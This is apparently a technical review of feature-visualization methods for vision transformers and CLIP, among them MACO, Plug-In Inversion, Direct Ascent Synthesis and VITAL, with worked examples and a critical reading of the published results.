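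### The spectrum of ViT visualizations

The best evidence that this remedy fails on newer models comes from comparing the frequencies in visualizations and photographs. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to maximize each of the 1,000 ImageNet class scores of a ViT, producing ten images per class. They averaged the strength of each frequency over these images, and separately over ImageNet's training photographs. The visualizations had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs. They did not see this effect in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks.

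Fel and colleagues' quality scores also suggest that the Fourier weights help little on transformers. They compared the Fourier method with optimization in pixel space, using the same ten random transformations for both, and measured the FID, a distance between the synthetic images and photographs (lower is better). The Fourier images scored slightly better on a ViT (257.8 against 268.6) and slightly worse on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes (250.3 against 247.1).

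The ViT's Fourier images contained information about the intended class, even if a person has trouble seeing it. Six other classifiers recognized between 25% and 62% of the images as that class, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

Fel and colleagues suggest that the boost to low frequencies stops working once a model is too deep, so that high frequencies "eventually come through". This may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the ViT also differs from LeNet and VGG in its patches, attention layers and residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. ResNet50V2, where the method also failed, has both residual connections and many layers. Pooling alone doesn't explain the effect, since VGG pools repeatedly and did not show it. Testing the depth hypothesis would require training the same architecture at several depths and comparing the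 spectra.

The next section covers their own remedy, which fixes the strength of every frequency. Other researchers let these strengths vary and relied on stronger augmentations.

### Plug-In Inversion

The first recipe to produce recognizable class images from ViTs with augmentations alone was the one by Ghiasi and colleagues. It has no penalty term. For a 224-pixel image it works as follows:

1. Start with a 28-pixel square of random noise.
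2. Enlarge the square to 42 pixels and add a border of fresh noise to bring it to 56.
3. Optimize the class score for 400 steps. At each step, shift the image at random and average the loss over up to 32 copies with different colour shifts.
4. Repeat the enlarging, padding and optimizing until the image reaches its full size, after seven stages and 2,800 steps.

The colour shift multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and subtracts a random constant. In the reported tests, it made the total variation penalty unnecessary but produced unnatural colours. Growing the image in stages makes the optimizer set the coarse layout first, and the noisy border keeps the main content near the centre. This is a prior on composition, so a centred object in one of these pictures is not evidence of a positional bias in the network.

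Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the settings on a ResNet-50 and then used them unchanged on dozens of networks, including ViT-Large. They also made one image per ImageNet class from ViT-B/32 and tested them on a range of other classifiers. These recognized 77.0% of the images on average, compared with 35.2% for images made with DeepDream, an older method that uses total variation and squared-norm penalties. ViT-B/32 itself classified both sets perfectly, so its output could not have been used to tell the good images from the bad ones.

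The advantage didn't extend to every architecture. For ResMLP, a network that also works on patches but has no attention, other classifiers recognized 49.2% of the new images and 51.3% of the DeepDream ones. DeepDream's penalties also need tuning for each network, so poor settings may explain part of the large gap on the ViT.

These were class scores. When the same group visualized feed-forward neurons later that year, it brought the total variation penalty back.

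### Inverting CLIP with augmentations

CLIP maps images and captions to vectors in the same space, so a caption can serve as the target. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, maximized the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

> maximize over x:  cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − penalties

V and T are CLIP's image and text encoders, and p is the caption. A is a random change of position, angle, scale and colour, with noise added half the time. The penalties are total variation and the sum of absolute pixel values. The image grows from 64 to 128 to 224 pixels over 3,400 steps.

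Most of the examples come from ViT-B/16, and many are easy to recognize, such as a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals. Some also reveal errors. For example, the caption "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog, which fits earlier evidence that CLIP treats a caption largely as an unordered set of words.

Kazemi and colleagues think that inverting CLIP gives better images than inverting ImageNet classifiers because CLIP was trained on more data. In their examples from CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder, the images look better for the model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs than for those trained on 12 or 15 million. But the datasets also differ in content, and the comparison is based on a few pictures.

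One result is a reason to interpret such images cautiously. The caption "A beautiful landscape" produced images that a safety filter flagged as sexual in three separate runs. In CLIP's space, the words closest to the caption were harmless ones like "scenic" and "mountains", while those closest to the synthesized image were mostly obscenities. Kazemi and colleagues see this as a sign of poorly filtered training data. It may be, but the image also scored well on the caption while lying close to very different words, as an adversarial example would. They acknowledge that behaviour found by inversion need not appear when people use CLIP normally.

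Fort and Whitaker got similar results with a different parameterization. They represent the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size, and optimize all the layers together. The one-pixel layer collects gradient from all 50,176 positions in the image, so broad colour and brightness change faster than fine detail. This is also preconditioning, since the finest layer alone could still represent any image.

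Each step uses 32 copies of the image, altered by random shifts of up to 56 pixels and strong noise, and the method needs only 100 steps. Optimizing raw pixels gave static. Augmentations and an ensemble of three ViT-B/32 CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent picture. The picture's power at spatial frequency f falls off roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs.

That is evidence that boosting low frequencies can work on a transformer. It doesn't directly rebut Fel and colleagues, because the target is a CLIP embedding instead of an ImageNet class score, and ViT-B/32 is not a large model. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Their prompts also affect how the pictures can be interpreted. Some ask for "volumetric lighting" or discourage written text, which improves the picture but gives little information about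 the concept.

### Intermediate layers

Results for the internal layers of a ViT are weaker. Zhu and Cangelosi maximized single entries of the token vectors in layers 1 to 5 of ViT-B/16, combining each entry's values across all tokens. They ran 1,000 steps per image. The first two layers gave dots, lines and stripes, and layer 5 gave complex patterns spread over the whole image. Even the class-score images were more diffuse for the ViT than for three convolutional networks.

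The study interprets the early patterns as low-level texture and alignment with the token grid. However, a regular pattern of dots could also be an artefact of the patches, and combining all tokens can favour repeated texture. The study may also understate what a weak prior can do, because single entries of the token vector are worse targets than feed-forward neurons. Its conclusion that optimization gets harder as models grow is based on four networks of different designs, with 4.2 to 86 million parameters.

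### Adversarially robust models

If sensitivity to tiny changes causes the noise, one can remove the sensitivity instead of constraining the image. Adversarial training does this by searching for the most damaging small change to each training image and teaching the network to resist it. One version that Croce and colleagues used minimizes

> max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255:  ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original image encoder, φ is the robust copy and δ is a change of at most 4/255 to any pixel value. The robust copy has to give the altered image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean one. Two passes through ImageNet were enough.

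Croce and colleagues then inverted embeddings by gradient ascent from a slightly noisy grey image. They used no augmentations or smoothness penalty and only limited the total distance from the starting image. Ordinary CLIP produced noise. The robust copies produced recognizable subjects with roughly the right colours and layout, and sometimes small lettering, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. Most of these examples come from a convolutional encoder, ConvNeXt-B. A robust DINO ViT-B/16 also recovered features of the original images, but often with visible square patches.

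To check this with numbers, they reconstructed 100 photographs with each model, then used every model to score how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the scores from two of these models.

| Model used for the reconstruction | Similarity according to ordinary CLIP | Similarity according to ordinary DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
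| Robust CLIP, trained as above | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary DINO | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Noisy reconstructions from ordinary CLIP match the target almost perfectly in CLIP's own features but hardly at all in DINO's. Reconstructions from the robust model match the target much better in DINO's features.

However, the robust model is a different network from the one in use. It classifies unaltered images less accurately, and its similarity judgments are closer to those of people. On the test described earlier, the robust ViT-B/16 matched human judgments 90.6% of the time, up from 85.1%. If the original network relies on fragile patterns to make its decisions, adversarial training suppresses the patterns that a faithful visualization should reveal.

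In the table's first column, ordinary CLIP gives the readable reconstructions a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 for the static produced by inverting it, so the readable images are not close inversions of ordinary CLIP. Augmentations have the advantage of leaving the network unchanged. With 32 altered views per step, Croce and colleagues also got interpretable images from ordinary CLIP when optimizing for captions, though these had more high-frequency noise than images from the robust copies.

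## Constraining the frequencies of the image

We can also remove the noise by restricting the image instead of changing the network through adversarial training. The Fourier weights in *Feature Visualization* slow the growth of high frequencies, but these can still build up over a few hundred steps. Fel and colleagues prevent this with magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO). MACO fixes the amplitude of each frequency to its average in photographs and optimizes only the phase, which sets the position of each wave.

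### The algorithm

A Fourier transform represents an image as one complex number per wave, which one can write as r·e^(iφ). The magnitude r is the wave's strength, and the phase φ is its position, expressed as an angle. The older Fourier method optimizes the real and imaginary parts of each number, so it changes strength and position together. MACO separates them:

1. Compute the magnitude of every frequency in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average over the photographs. The result, r, can serve for every later visualization.
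2. Draw all the phases φ at random between −π and π.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)).
4. Add random noise, cut out a random crop and resize it for the network.
5. Compute the unit's response s to this crop and move the phases along the gradient: φ ← φ + η · ∂s/∂φ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then build the final image from the last phases.

The noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each crop covers a fraction of the image drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Fel and colleagues run 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. They use no penalty term, so there is no weight λ to tune. Noise and cropping are the only random changes, compared with the ten they use with the Fourier method.

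MACO optimizes the phase and fixes the magnitude because, according to the paper's summary of the psychophysics, people recognize objects by phase. One of the five papers cited for this seems to point the other way, at least for scenes. In their title, Guyader and colleagues (2004) describe rapid scene categorization as "an amplitude-based process", and amplitude is another word for magnitude. If a network also uses magnitude to tell a beach from a forest, MACO can't show it, because every image gets the same magnitudes.

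The user still has to choose some of the method's settings, and the group's two libraries both differ from the paper. The group maintains one for TensorFlow, which is documented in Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*. It has also released a smaller one for PyTorch, whose defaults are listed on Ecosyste.ms' *Horama* page.

| Setting | Paper | Xplique | Horama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
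| Image side in pixels | 512 | 512 | 1,000 |
| Crops per step | 1, as printed | 32 | 6 |
| Crop size | 25% on average | falls from 50% to 5% | 20% to 25% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

According to Horama's instructions, tuning these values is crucial, and the recommended noise is about 10% of the input range. However, the default noise of 0.1 is only 2% of the default range of −2.5 to 2.5.

The crop size probably affects the look of the pictures most. Since the network only receives crops, almost every part of the image has to excite the unit by itself. One large shark would leave some crops with only water, which would excite a shark unit weakly, while many small sharks would excite it in every crop. Cropping should therefore favour repetition, much as summing a feature over all patches does.

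### A four-pixel example

Take a row of four pixels with Fourier magnitudes (4, 2, 1, 2). The first number is the sum of the pixels. The second and fourth belong to the same wave, which completes one cycle across the row, because the frequencies of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs with equal magnitudes and opposite phases. The third belongs to the wave that alternates from one pixel to the next. If φ is the phase of the one-cycle wave, the middle of the three frequencies, and the other phases stay at zero, pixel n (counting from 0) has the value

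> xₙ = 1 + cos(πn/2 + φ) + ¼ · (−1)ⁿ

Two choices of φ give two quite different images:

| Phase φ | Pixels | Sum of squares (energy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75) | 6.25 |
| π/2 | (1.25, −0.25, 1.25, 1.75) | 6.25 |

The energy is the same because it depends only on the magnitudes: (4² + 2² + 1² + 2²)/4 = 6.25. Both images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so their contrast is also the same. Changing the phase only changes where the contrast appears in the image.

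The autocorrelation doesn't change either. It measures how strongly pixels a given distance apart resemble each other. Multiplying each pixel by its right-hand neighbour (the last by the first) and adding up the products gives 3.75 for both images. *Stochastic Geometry Models for Texture Synthesis of Machined Metallic Surfaces* (2024) uses this fact to imitate sandblasted metal. It generates textures that have random phases but keep a sample's magnitudes, and therefore its autocorrelation.

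One pixel in the second image is negative, which an ordinary image format doesn't allow. Fixing the magnitudes doesn't keep pixels within the valid range, so an implementation has to clip the pixels or squash them with a smooth function. Either step changes the magnitudes slightly, so the constraint holds exactly only before that step.

### What the constraint excludes

Fixing the magnitudes rules out many images. A blank row of ones has magnitudes (4, 0, 0, 0), and a single bright pixel, (4, 0, 0, 0), has magnitudes (4, 4, 4, 4). Neither matches (4, 2, 1, 2), so MACO could not produce them even if one of them were the image the unit responds to most. The same is true of an evenly striped image or a small object on a plain background, unless its magnitudes match the average.

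The constraint removes about half the degrees of freedom. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values and roughly 393,000 independent phases. The remaining space is still enormous, and most of the images in it don't look like photographs.

Before the first step, MACO's image has random phases and already satisfies the constraint in full. Texture synthesis researchers have long studied such images. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017) describes a method that keeps the magnitudes of a sample image and randomizes its phases. The method works very well for "micro-textures", which the magnitudes describe completely. *VibrantLeaves* (2025) gives grass, sand and distant clouds as examples. The method doesn't preserve objects. When *Motion clouds* (2012) gradually perturbed the phases of a filmed natural scene, the forms disappeared, although the overall motion stayed the same.

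Random phases combined with ImageNet's average spectrum give soft, cloud-like noise, so Fel and colleagues are wrong to say that the fixed magnitudes ensure that the images "lie in the space of natural images". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to visualize groups of neurons, repeats the claim in almost the same terms. Xplique's documentation adds the words "in the Fourier domain", but this still overstates the similarity. The average over a million photographs is smoother than the spectrum of most individual photographs, which has peaks caused by features such as stripes, fences or horizons.

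MACO enforces one statistic of natural images, and the network and the random crops determine everything else. This makes it a weak prior in the sense used here. The enforced averages contain no information about what a shark looks like, so a recognizable shark must come from something other than the prior.

### The transparency map

Because the contrast is fixed, the optimizer can't leave the rest of the image blank when a unit responds to a bird's head. Some of the initial clouds remain in those areas, and a viewer may mistake them for part of what the unit detects.

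Fel and colleagues deal with this by making the less important areas transparent. The chain rule gives the phase gradient as

> ∂s/∂φ = ∂s/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

so the computation produces the pixel gradient ∂s/∂x anyway. MACO adds up its absolute values over all the steps:

> α ← α + |∂s/∂x|

The higher a pixel's total α, the more opaque it is in the final picture. The idea resembles SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of a photograph to find the pixels that most affect its output.

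The map records where changes to the image would have affected the unit during the optimization, which is related to, but not the same as, where the unit's preferred pattern ended up. Early gradients, from an image that is still mostly clouds, count as much as late ones. Pixels near the border also fall into fewer random crops than pixels in the centre, so they collect less gradient even if the unit has no preference for the centre. A faded area may therefore contain something the unit responds to, so viewing the picture without the map is useful too.

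### Scores for three networks

To compare methods, Fel and colleagues made 500 images per network, each for the score of one ImageNet class. They used a ViT, a FlexiViT and a ResNetV2. The other two methods are the Fourier and pixel-space optimization compared earlier. There are three measures:

- Plausibility is the distance from an image to the nearest real photograph of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers.
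- FID, as before, is the distance from real photographs, here based on the features of a separate network, Inception v3.
- Transferability is the share of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class. The table shows the average over six classifiers.

| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
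| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores best in every comparison, but its margins vary widely. It improves the FID by only 2% to 8% over the Fourier method, and all the values are poor, so by this measure MACO's images are still far from photographs. However, the FID tends to come out too high on small samples, and 500 images is a small sample for it.

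Transferability is the most convincing of the three. Noise tailored to one network usually has little effect on another. EfficientNet recognizes 88% of the FlexiViT images, compared with 25% for the Fourier method, so the images must contain something that both networks associate with the class. Some of the gain could come from the spectrum itself, because all of these classifiers were trained on photographs and may more easily classify images with the usual balance of frequencies.

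The scores apply only to class outputs. Fel and colleagues also visualized channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, but they present these pictures without scores because a channel has no set of real images to compare them with. They observe that the pictures become more abstract as the models become more complex. Some pictures from a ViT contained "phantom objects", which they interpret as a sign that the network ignores exact hue. They attribute this insensitivity to the way such models are trained. Their explanation is plausible, but excess contrast could also produce faint extra shapes, and they did not test which explanation is right.

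### The contribution of each part

An ablation on FlexiViT removes the parts of MACO one after another, and the removals accumulate over the first four rows of the table.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| No transparency map | 618 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| No crops | 680 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| No noise | 707 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with random changes | 673 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
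| Fourier without them | 736 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The values differ from those in the main comparison, where FlexiViT had a plausibility of 1,473 and an FID of 230.7, so only differences within this table mean much.

The images made without crops and noise have exactly the same average spectrum as those from full MACO, but they score more than twice as high and are less realistic on both measures. The constraint therefore allows many unrealistic images with very high scores, and fixing the magnitudes does nothing to stop the optimizer from reaching them.

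Judging by the two versions without random changes, the constraint alone seems to achieve very little. Fixing the magnitudes slightly improves the plausibility (from 736 to 707) and slightly worsens the FID (from 312.5 to 324.5). The class score drops only from 12.4 to 11.7, even though the optimizer has half as many degrees of freedom.

The crops make the biggest difference in the ablation, where removing them accounts for 91 of the 116 points by which the FID rises. MACO with crops and noise clearly beats the Fourier method with its ten random changes, so crops may work better once the spectrum is right. But the two methods use different random changes. The ablation has no version of the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise, so the results don't show how much of MACO's advantage comes from the fixed magnitudes that gave the method its name.

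Removing the transparency map worsens plausibility by 46 points, while removing the noise worsens it by only 27, although Fel and colleagues call the map a post-processing step with no significant effect on the scores. Fading out the leftover clouds apparently makes an image look more like the class to the network. This is reasonable, but it means that part of full MACO's plausibility comes from hiding parts of the image.

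### A test on larger transformers

The ViTs in these tests weren't especially large. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried MACO on two versions of ViT-Large while developing a competing method, described in the next section. They checked whether the network's own top prediction for a finished image was the intended class, and whether CLIP picked the right class from among the class names. They also computed an FID from the features of a ResNet50.

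| Network | Method | Own network correct | CLIP correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 947 |
| | Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% | 991 |
| ViT-L/32 | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% | 2,319 |
| | Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% | 1,983 |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |

MACO again does better than the Fourier method on every measure except the FID on ViT-L/32, but the results are still bad in absolute terms. In the same test, CLIP gets 4% of MACO's images for ViT-L/16 right, compared with about 65% to 69% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also found highly repetitive patterns in MACO's images, as one would expect if every crop has to excite the unit.

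The networks misclassify most of the images that MACO makes for them, even though plain gradient ascent easily reaches the intended class. Görgün and colleagues think that MACO adds irrelevant features which mislead the network. The crops may also contribute, because the optimizer scores only enlarged pieces of the image, never the whole image at its final size. Raising the raw score for "candle" also doesn't lower the score of any other class, so another class can still score higher.

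Their setup may have put MACO at a disadvantage, because their images were 224 pixels wide, while those of Fel and colleagues were 512. If the 25% refers to the side of the crop, an average crop is 128 pixels wide in the larger image but only 56 in the smaller one, and enlarging a 56-pixel crop to fill the network's input leaves little fine detail. I would therefore be cautious about the exact percentages.

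 At 23 to 28 seconds per image, the method is at least cheap enough for anyone to try several settings.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker take nearly the opposite approach in Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS), the multi-resolution method introduced above. MACO removes half of the optimizer's freedom, while DAS adds far more parameters than the image has pixel values. It builds the image as

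> x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ enlarge(Pᵣ) )

where Pᵣ is a small image of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and "enlarge" stretches each small image to full size. The tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The idea comes from an earlier paper by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which used such sums to make adversarial attacks that people can interpret.

If every resolution from 1 to 224 takes part, the number of parameters is

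> 3 · (1² + 2² + … + 224²) = 11,314,800

for an image with 150,528 pixel values, or about 75 parameters per value. The extra parameters exclude no image and only affect which ones the optimizer reaches first.

Fort and Whitaker use plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 and stop after only 100 steps. Stopping early is part of the prior, since a longer run gives the fine components more time to grow relative to the coarse ones.

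### Why the spectrum looks natural

DAS images have a 1/f² spectrum, like photographs. A short calculation suggests a simpler explanation for this than CLIP having learned the statistics of photographs.

Suppose the pixel gradient contains a wave with f cycles across the image. A component Pᵣ can represent this wave only if r is at least 2f. Each entry of Pᵣ covers (224/r)² pixels and collects the gradient from all of them, so gradient descent moves it about that many times as far as a single pixel. Adding up the components gives the speed at which the wave grows:

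> speed(f) ≈ Σ (224/r)², for r from 2f to 224
>
> ≈ 224² · (1/(2f) − 1/224)

At low and middle frequencies, a wave's growth rate is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. A wave with 2 cycles grows about 13 times as fast as one with 20. Power is the square of strength, so a gradient that is equally strong at all frequencies would give an image whose power falls off as about 1/f².

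The calculation describes only the early steps and ignores the tanh, the shifts and the noise. Still, the parameterization alone would produce about the right spectrum, even with a network that had learned nothing about photographs. It would not produce the layout or recognizable objects such as a panda. Adam would weaken the effect on the spectrum, because it shrinks the large steps of the coarse components.

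Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe the spectrum of the attacks inconsistently. In the text, they write that the attacks follow the power distribution of natural images, but in a caption they call the distribution "very white-noise-like", which would mean equal power at all frequencies.

Fort and Whitaker also used DAS to reconstruct photographs from CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers. The image has 294 pixel values for each of those numbers, so the embedding doesn't determine most of the detail. The multi-resolution sum, the random changes and the starting point all influence the detail that the optimizer adds.

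### What the ensemble and the prompts add

Some of the results come from three CLIP models at once. The optimizer maximizes their average similarity score, which favours patterns that all three respond to. For example, a pattern that raises the first model's score by 0.30 and leaves the others unchanged raises the average by 0.10. A pattern that raises all three scores by 0.15 raises the average by 0.15, so the optimization favours it, even though the first model responds only half as strongly to it.

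Using an ensemble of three models is a good way to remove adversarial noise, which often works on only one model. But it also suppresses anything else peculiar to one model, such as a spurious cue that only that model learned, and finding such peculiarities is often the reason for visualizing a network. The other two models act as a prior stored in trained weights. They aren't generators, so they can't produce an image of a shark by themselves, but they influence which images of sharks the optimization favors. For reconstructions, the ensemble also provides more information about the photograph, because three embeddings of 512 numbers give 1,536 numbers in total.

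Fort and Whitaker report that one model is sufficient. But their step-by-step comparison added the multi-resolution sum to the ensemble, so it doesn't show how much the sum achieves with one model. Kazemi and colleagues used a single CLIP model in their objective, which makes their pictures easier to attribute to that model, although they needed explicit penalties to produce them.

Style prompts change the objective without adding outside weights. A prompt for dramatic lighting, or a negative prompt that steers the image away from written text, uses what the same network learned from captions. The picture shows what the network associates with the concept and the requested style together, and a viewer can't separate the two. For an internal unit, a style prompt amounts to the caption hint that Zhou and colleagues tested, which drastically changed the images while the unit's activation stayed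 about the same. A network without a text encoder would need a second network to score the prompt.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis with a single network

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) applies DAS without the ensemble to Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes both images and text. The method computes a direction for a word such as "Jupiter" from the activations the word causes at some layer, then optimizes an image so that the activations of its patches point in the same direction at that layer. The image is 448 pixels on a side and is the sum of 23 components, whose side lengths range from 8 to 448 pixels in steps of 20. The components have about 4.8 million parameters in total, compared with 602,112 pixel values in the image. Each run took 600 optimization steps.

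They tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers and asked GPT-5 what each image showed, with the category as a hint ("What animal is in the image?"). At layer 1, GPT-5 named the right concept for more than half of the animals, half of the activities and 70% of the seasons, though guessing among the four seasons would already give 25%. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. It failed on famous people and nationalities at every layer.

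So DAS can produce meaningful pictures from one network without style prompts. Layer 1 is the first layer of the language model, which comes after the complete vision encoder, so these pictures don't show an early visual layer. In Gemma's middle layers, recognition dropped sharply for nearly all categories. It stayed high in InternVL 3 8B, a similar model, but the researchers tested that model only on animals. They suspect that their objective doesn't suit Gemma's middle layers. If so, the failure is only weak evidence about whether the concepts are present there.

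Wybitul and colleagues also added a prior that weights the patches by a bell-shaped curve around the centre of the image, narrow at first and wider later, to get one central object instead of scattered fragments. The central placement therefore comes from the method, as does the noisy border in Plug-In Inversion. They suspect that their restrictions are sometimes too tight and hide concepts that would need a different kind of image.

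People would have trouble recognizing many of the images that GPT-5 identified, perhaps partly because many of them contain words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images, so the recognition rates include an unknown number of images that GPT-5 could identify just by reading the words.

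## Matching the activation statistics of real images

MACO takes only one statistic from photographs, and most of its images for ViT-Large missed the intended class. VITAL, the competing method by Görgün and colleagues, takes many more, and from inside the network. It runs real photographs through the network, records how strongly each channel responds, and changes a noise image until the channels respond to it in much the same way.

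VITAL's images are far easier to recognize than MACO's, but VITAL relies on photographs of white sharks to produce its image for "white shark".

### DeepInversion

The idea goes back to DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) as a way to train one network on images synthesized from another when the original data is unavailable. Many CNNs contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel and store a running mean and variance of its activations over the training data. DeepInversion optimizes a class score together with the penalty

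> R(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x) − σ̂ₗ²‖

where μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) are the channel means and variances at layer l for a batch of synthetic images, and the hats mark the stored values.

Yin and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained on images made with only total variation and squared-norm penalties classified 30% to 40% of real photographs correctly. Adding the new penalty raised this to between 84% and 91%.

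Ghiasi and colleagues point out that DeepInversion can't use this penalty on standard ViTs, because they have no batch-normalization layers. The method also needs large batches, because a single image rarely has the statistics of a whole dataset. For ResNet50, CLIP recognized 29.90% of the images that Görgün and colleagues made in batches of 64, but only 4.73% of those they made one at a time.

The stored statistics are averaged over all classes, so they are the same for every unit visualized. They seem to contribute mostly colour and texture. When Ghiasi and colleagues started DeepInversion from finished Plug-In Inversion images, the layout mostly stayed the same and the colours became more natural. VITAL collects separate statistics for each unit instead of averaging over all classes.

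### Sort matching

To make a class image, VITAL works as follows:

1. Pick 50 random training photographs of the class as references.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of every channel at about five layers. In a ViT, each channel has one value per patch.
3. Sort each channel's values within each photograph. Average the smallest values across the 50 photographs, then the second-smallest, and so on up to the largest.
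4. Run the synthetic image, which starts as noise, through the network and rank its values in the same channel.
5. Compare values of equal rank, square the differences and average them. Add up the results for all the layers.
6. Change the pixels to reduce this total, and repeat from step 4 with a small random shift of the image.

Total variation and squared-norm penalties can remove some remaining noise, and a transparency map like MACO's fades out the areas that the optimization barely changed.

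The ranking step comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, who used it to repaint one image in the style of another. Suppose a channel has values on only three patches, and there are two reference photographs:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0, 1, 5 |
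| Reference B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average by rank | | | | 0.5, 1.5, 4 |
| Synthetic image | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Target for the synthetic image | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | |

Patch 1 has the synthetic image's highest value, so its target is the highest average, 4. Patch 2 has the lowest value and gets 0.5, which leaves 1.5 for patch 3. The loss is

> [(2 − 4)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.5)²] / 3 = 1.5

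and its gradient raises all three values, the first one most. The ranks only decide which target belongs to which patch. With the targets in place, the loss is an ordinary squared difference, and backpropagation works as usual.

An image that repeats the same strong pattern everywhere gets a high loss. If the channel's value were 5 on all three patches, the loss would be about 11.2, although the sum of the activations would rise from 3 to 15. Repetition gives a low loss only if the references are repetitive too.

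Matching only means and variances would be cruder. The values (0, 0, 3) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, but the first describes one strong spot and the second a pattern that covers most of the image. The mean and variance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but Zhang and colleagues found that activations in a ResNet-18 were far from Gaussian.

Sorting discards position, so moving the 5 in reference A to another patch would not change the loss. Deeper layers partly make up for this, because a channel that responds to a cat's face needs eyes and a nose in roughly the right arrangement. But Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of a Persian cat to the matching loss, and their conference slides list poor spatial coherence as a limitation, particularly for objects that bend.

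### Choice of layers and cost

In ResNet50, matching only the early layers gives the colours and textures of the references. Later layers add shapes, but also more high-frequency noise. Matching the first and last blocks was enough for good images, though the final version uses all five blocks. For the two ViTs, VITAL matches the initial patch projection and a selection of later blocks, for a total of five layers.

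Some networks also need different weights for different layers. All layers have equal weight for ResNet50 and ViT-L/16, but the last block has a weight of 0.1 for ViT-L/32 and 100 for DenseNet121, another CNN. Without a rule for setting these weights, finding them for a new network will probably take some trial and error.

VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to process the reference images. This is slower than MACO but usually faster than DeepInversion, which takes one to three minutes. For an inner neuron, VITAL takes two to three minutes because it also estimates which activations are relevant to that neuron.

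### Removing the background

For an inner neuron, VITAL makes its reference images by cutting the training photographs into 64-pixel squares and enlarging them. It keeps the 50 crops that activate the neuron most, with at most one from each photograph. If the neuron detects animal ears, many of these crops may also contain grass. The channels that respond to grass will then be active in the references, and plain matching would put grass in the generated image even if the neuron doesn't use it.

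VITAL therefore matches the product of each activation and its relevance. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the target neuron's activation and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, LRP divides this value among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Suppose a grass channel has an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0, while a channel for the edge of an ear has an activation of 5 and a relevance of 0.4. Their products are 0 and 2, so minimizing the loss pushes the image toward ear edges and no longer toward grass.

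The loss neither rewards nor penalizes grass, since grass in the synthetic image would also have a product of 0. The areas where grass would appear therefore mostly stay as noise, and the transparency map hides them.

The same procedure works for a direction in activation space, with LRP starting from the direction at the position where the activations align with it most. Görgün and colleagues did this for concept directions in ResNet50. It should also work for SAE features, although they did not try those. For neurons that respond to several things, such as a ResNet50 channel that responded to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, they clustered 1,000 crops and made a separate image for each cluster.

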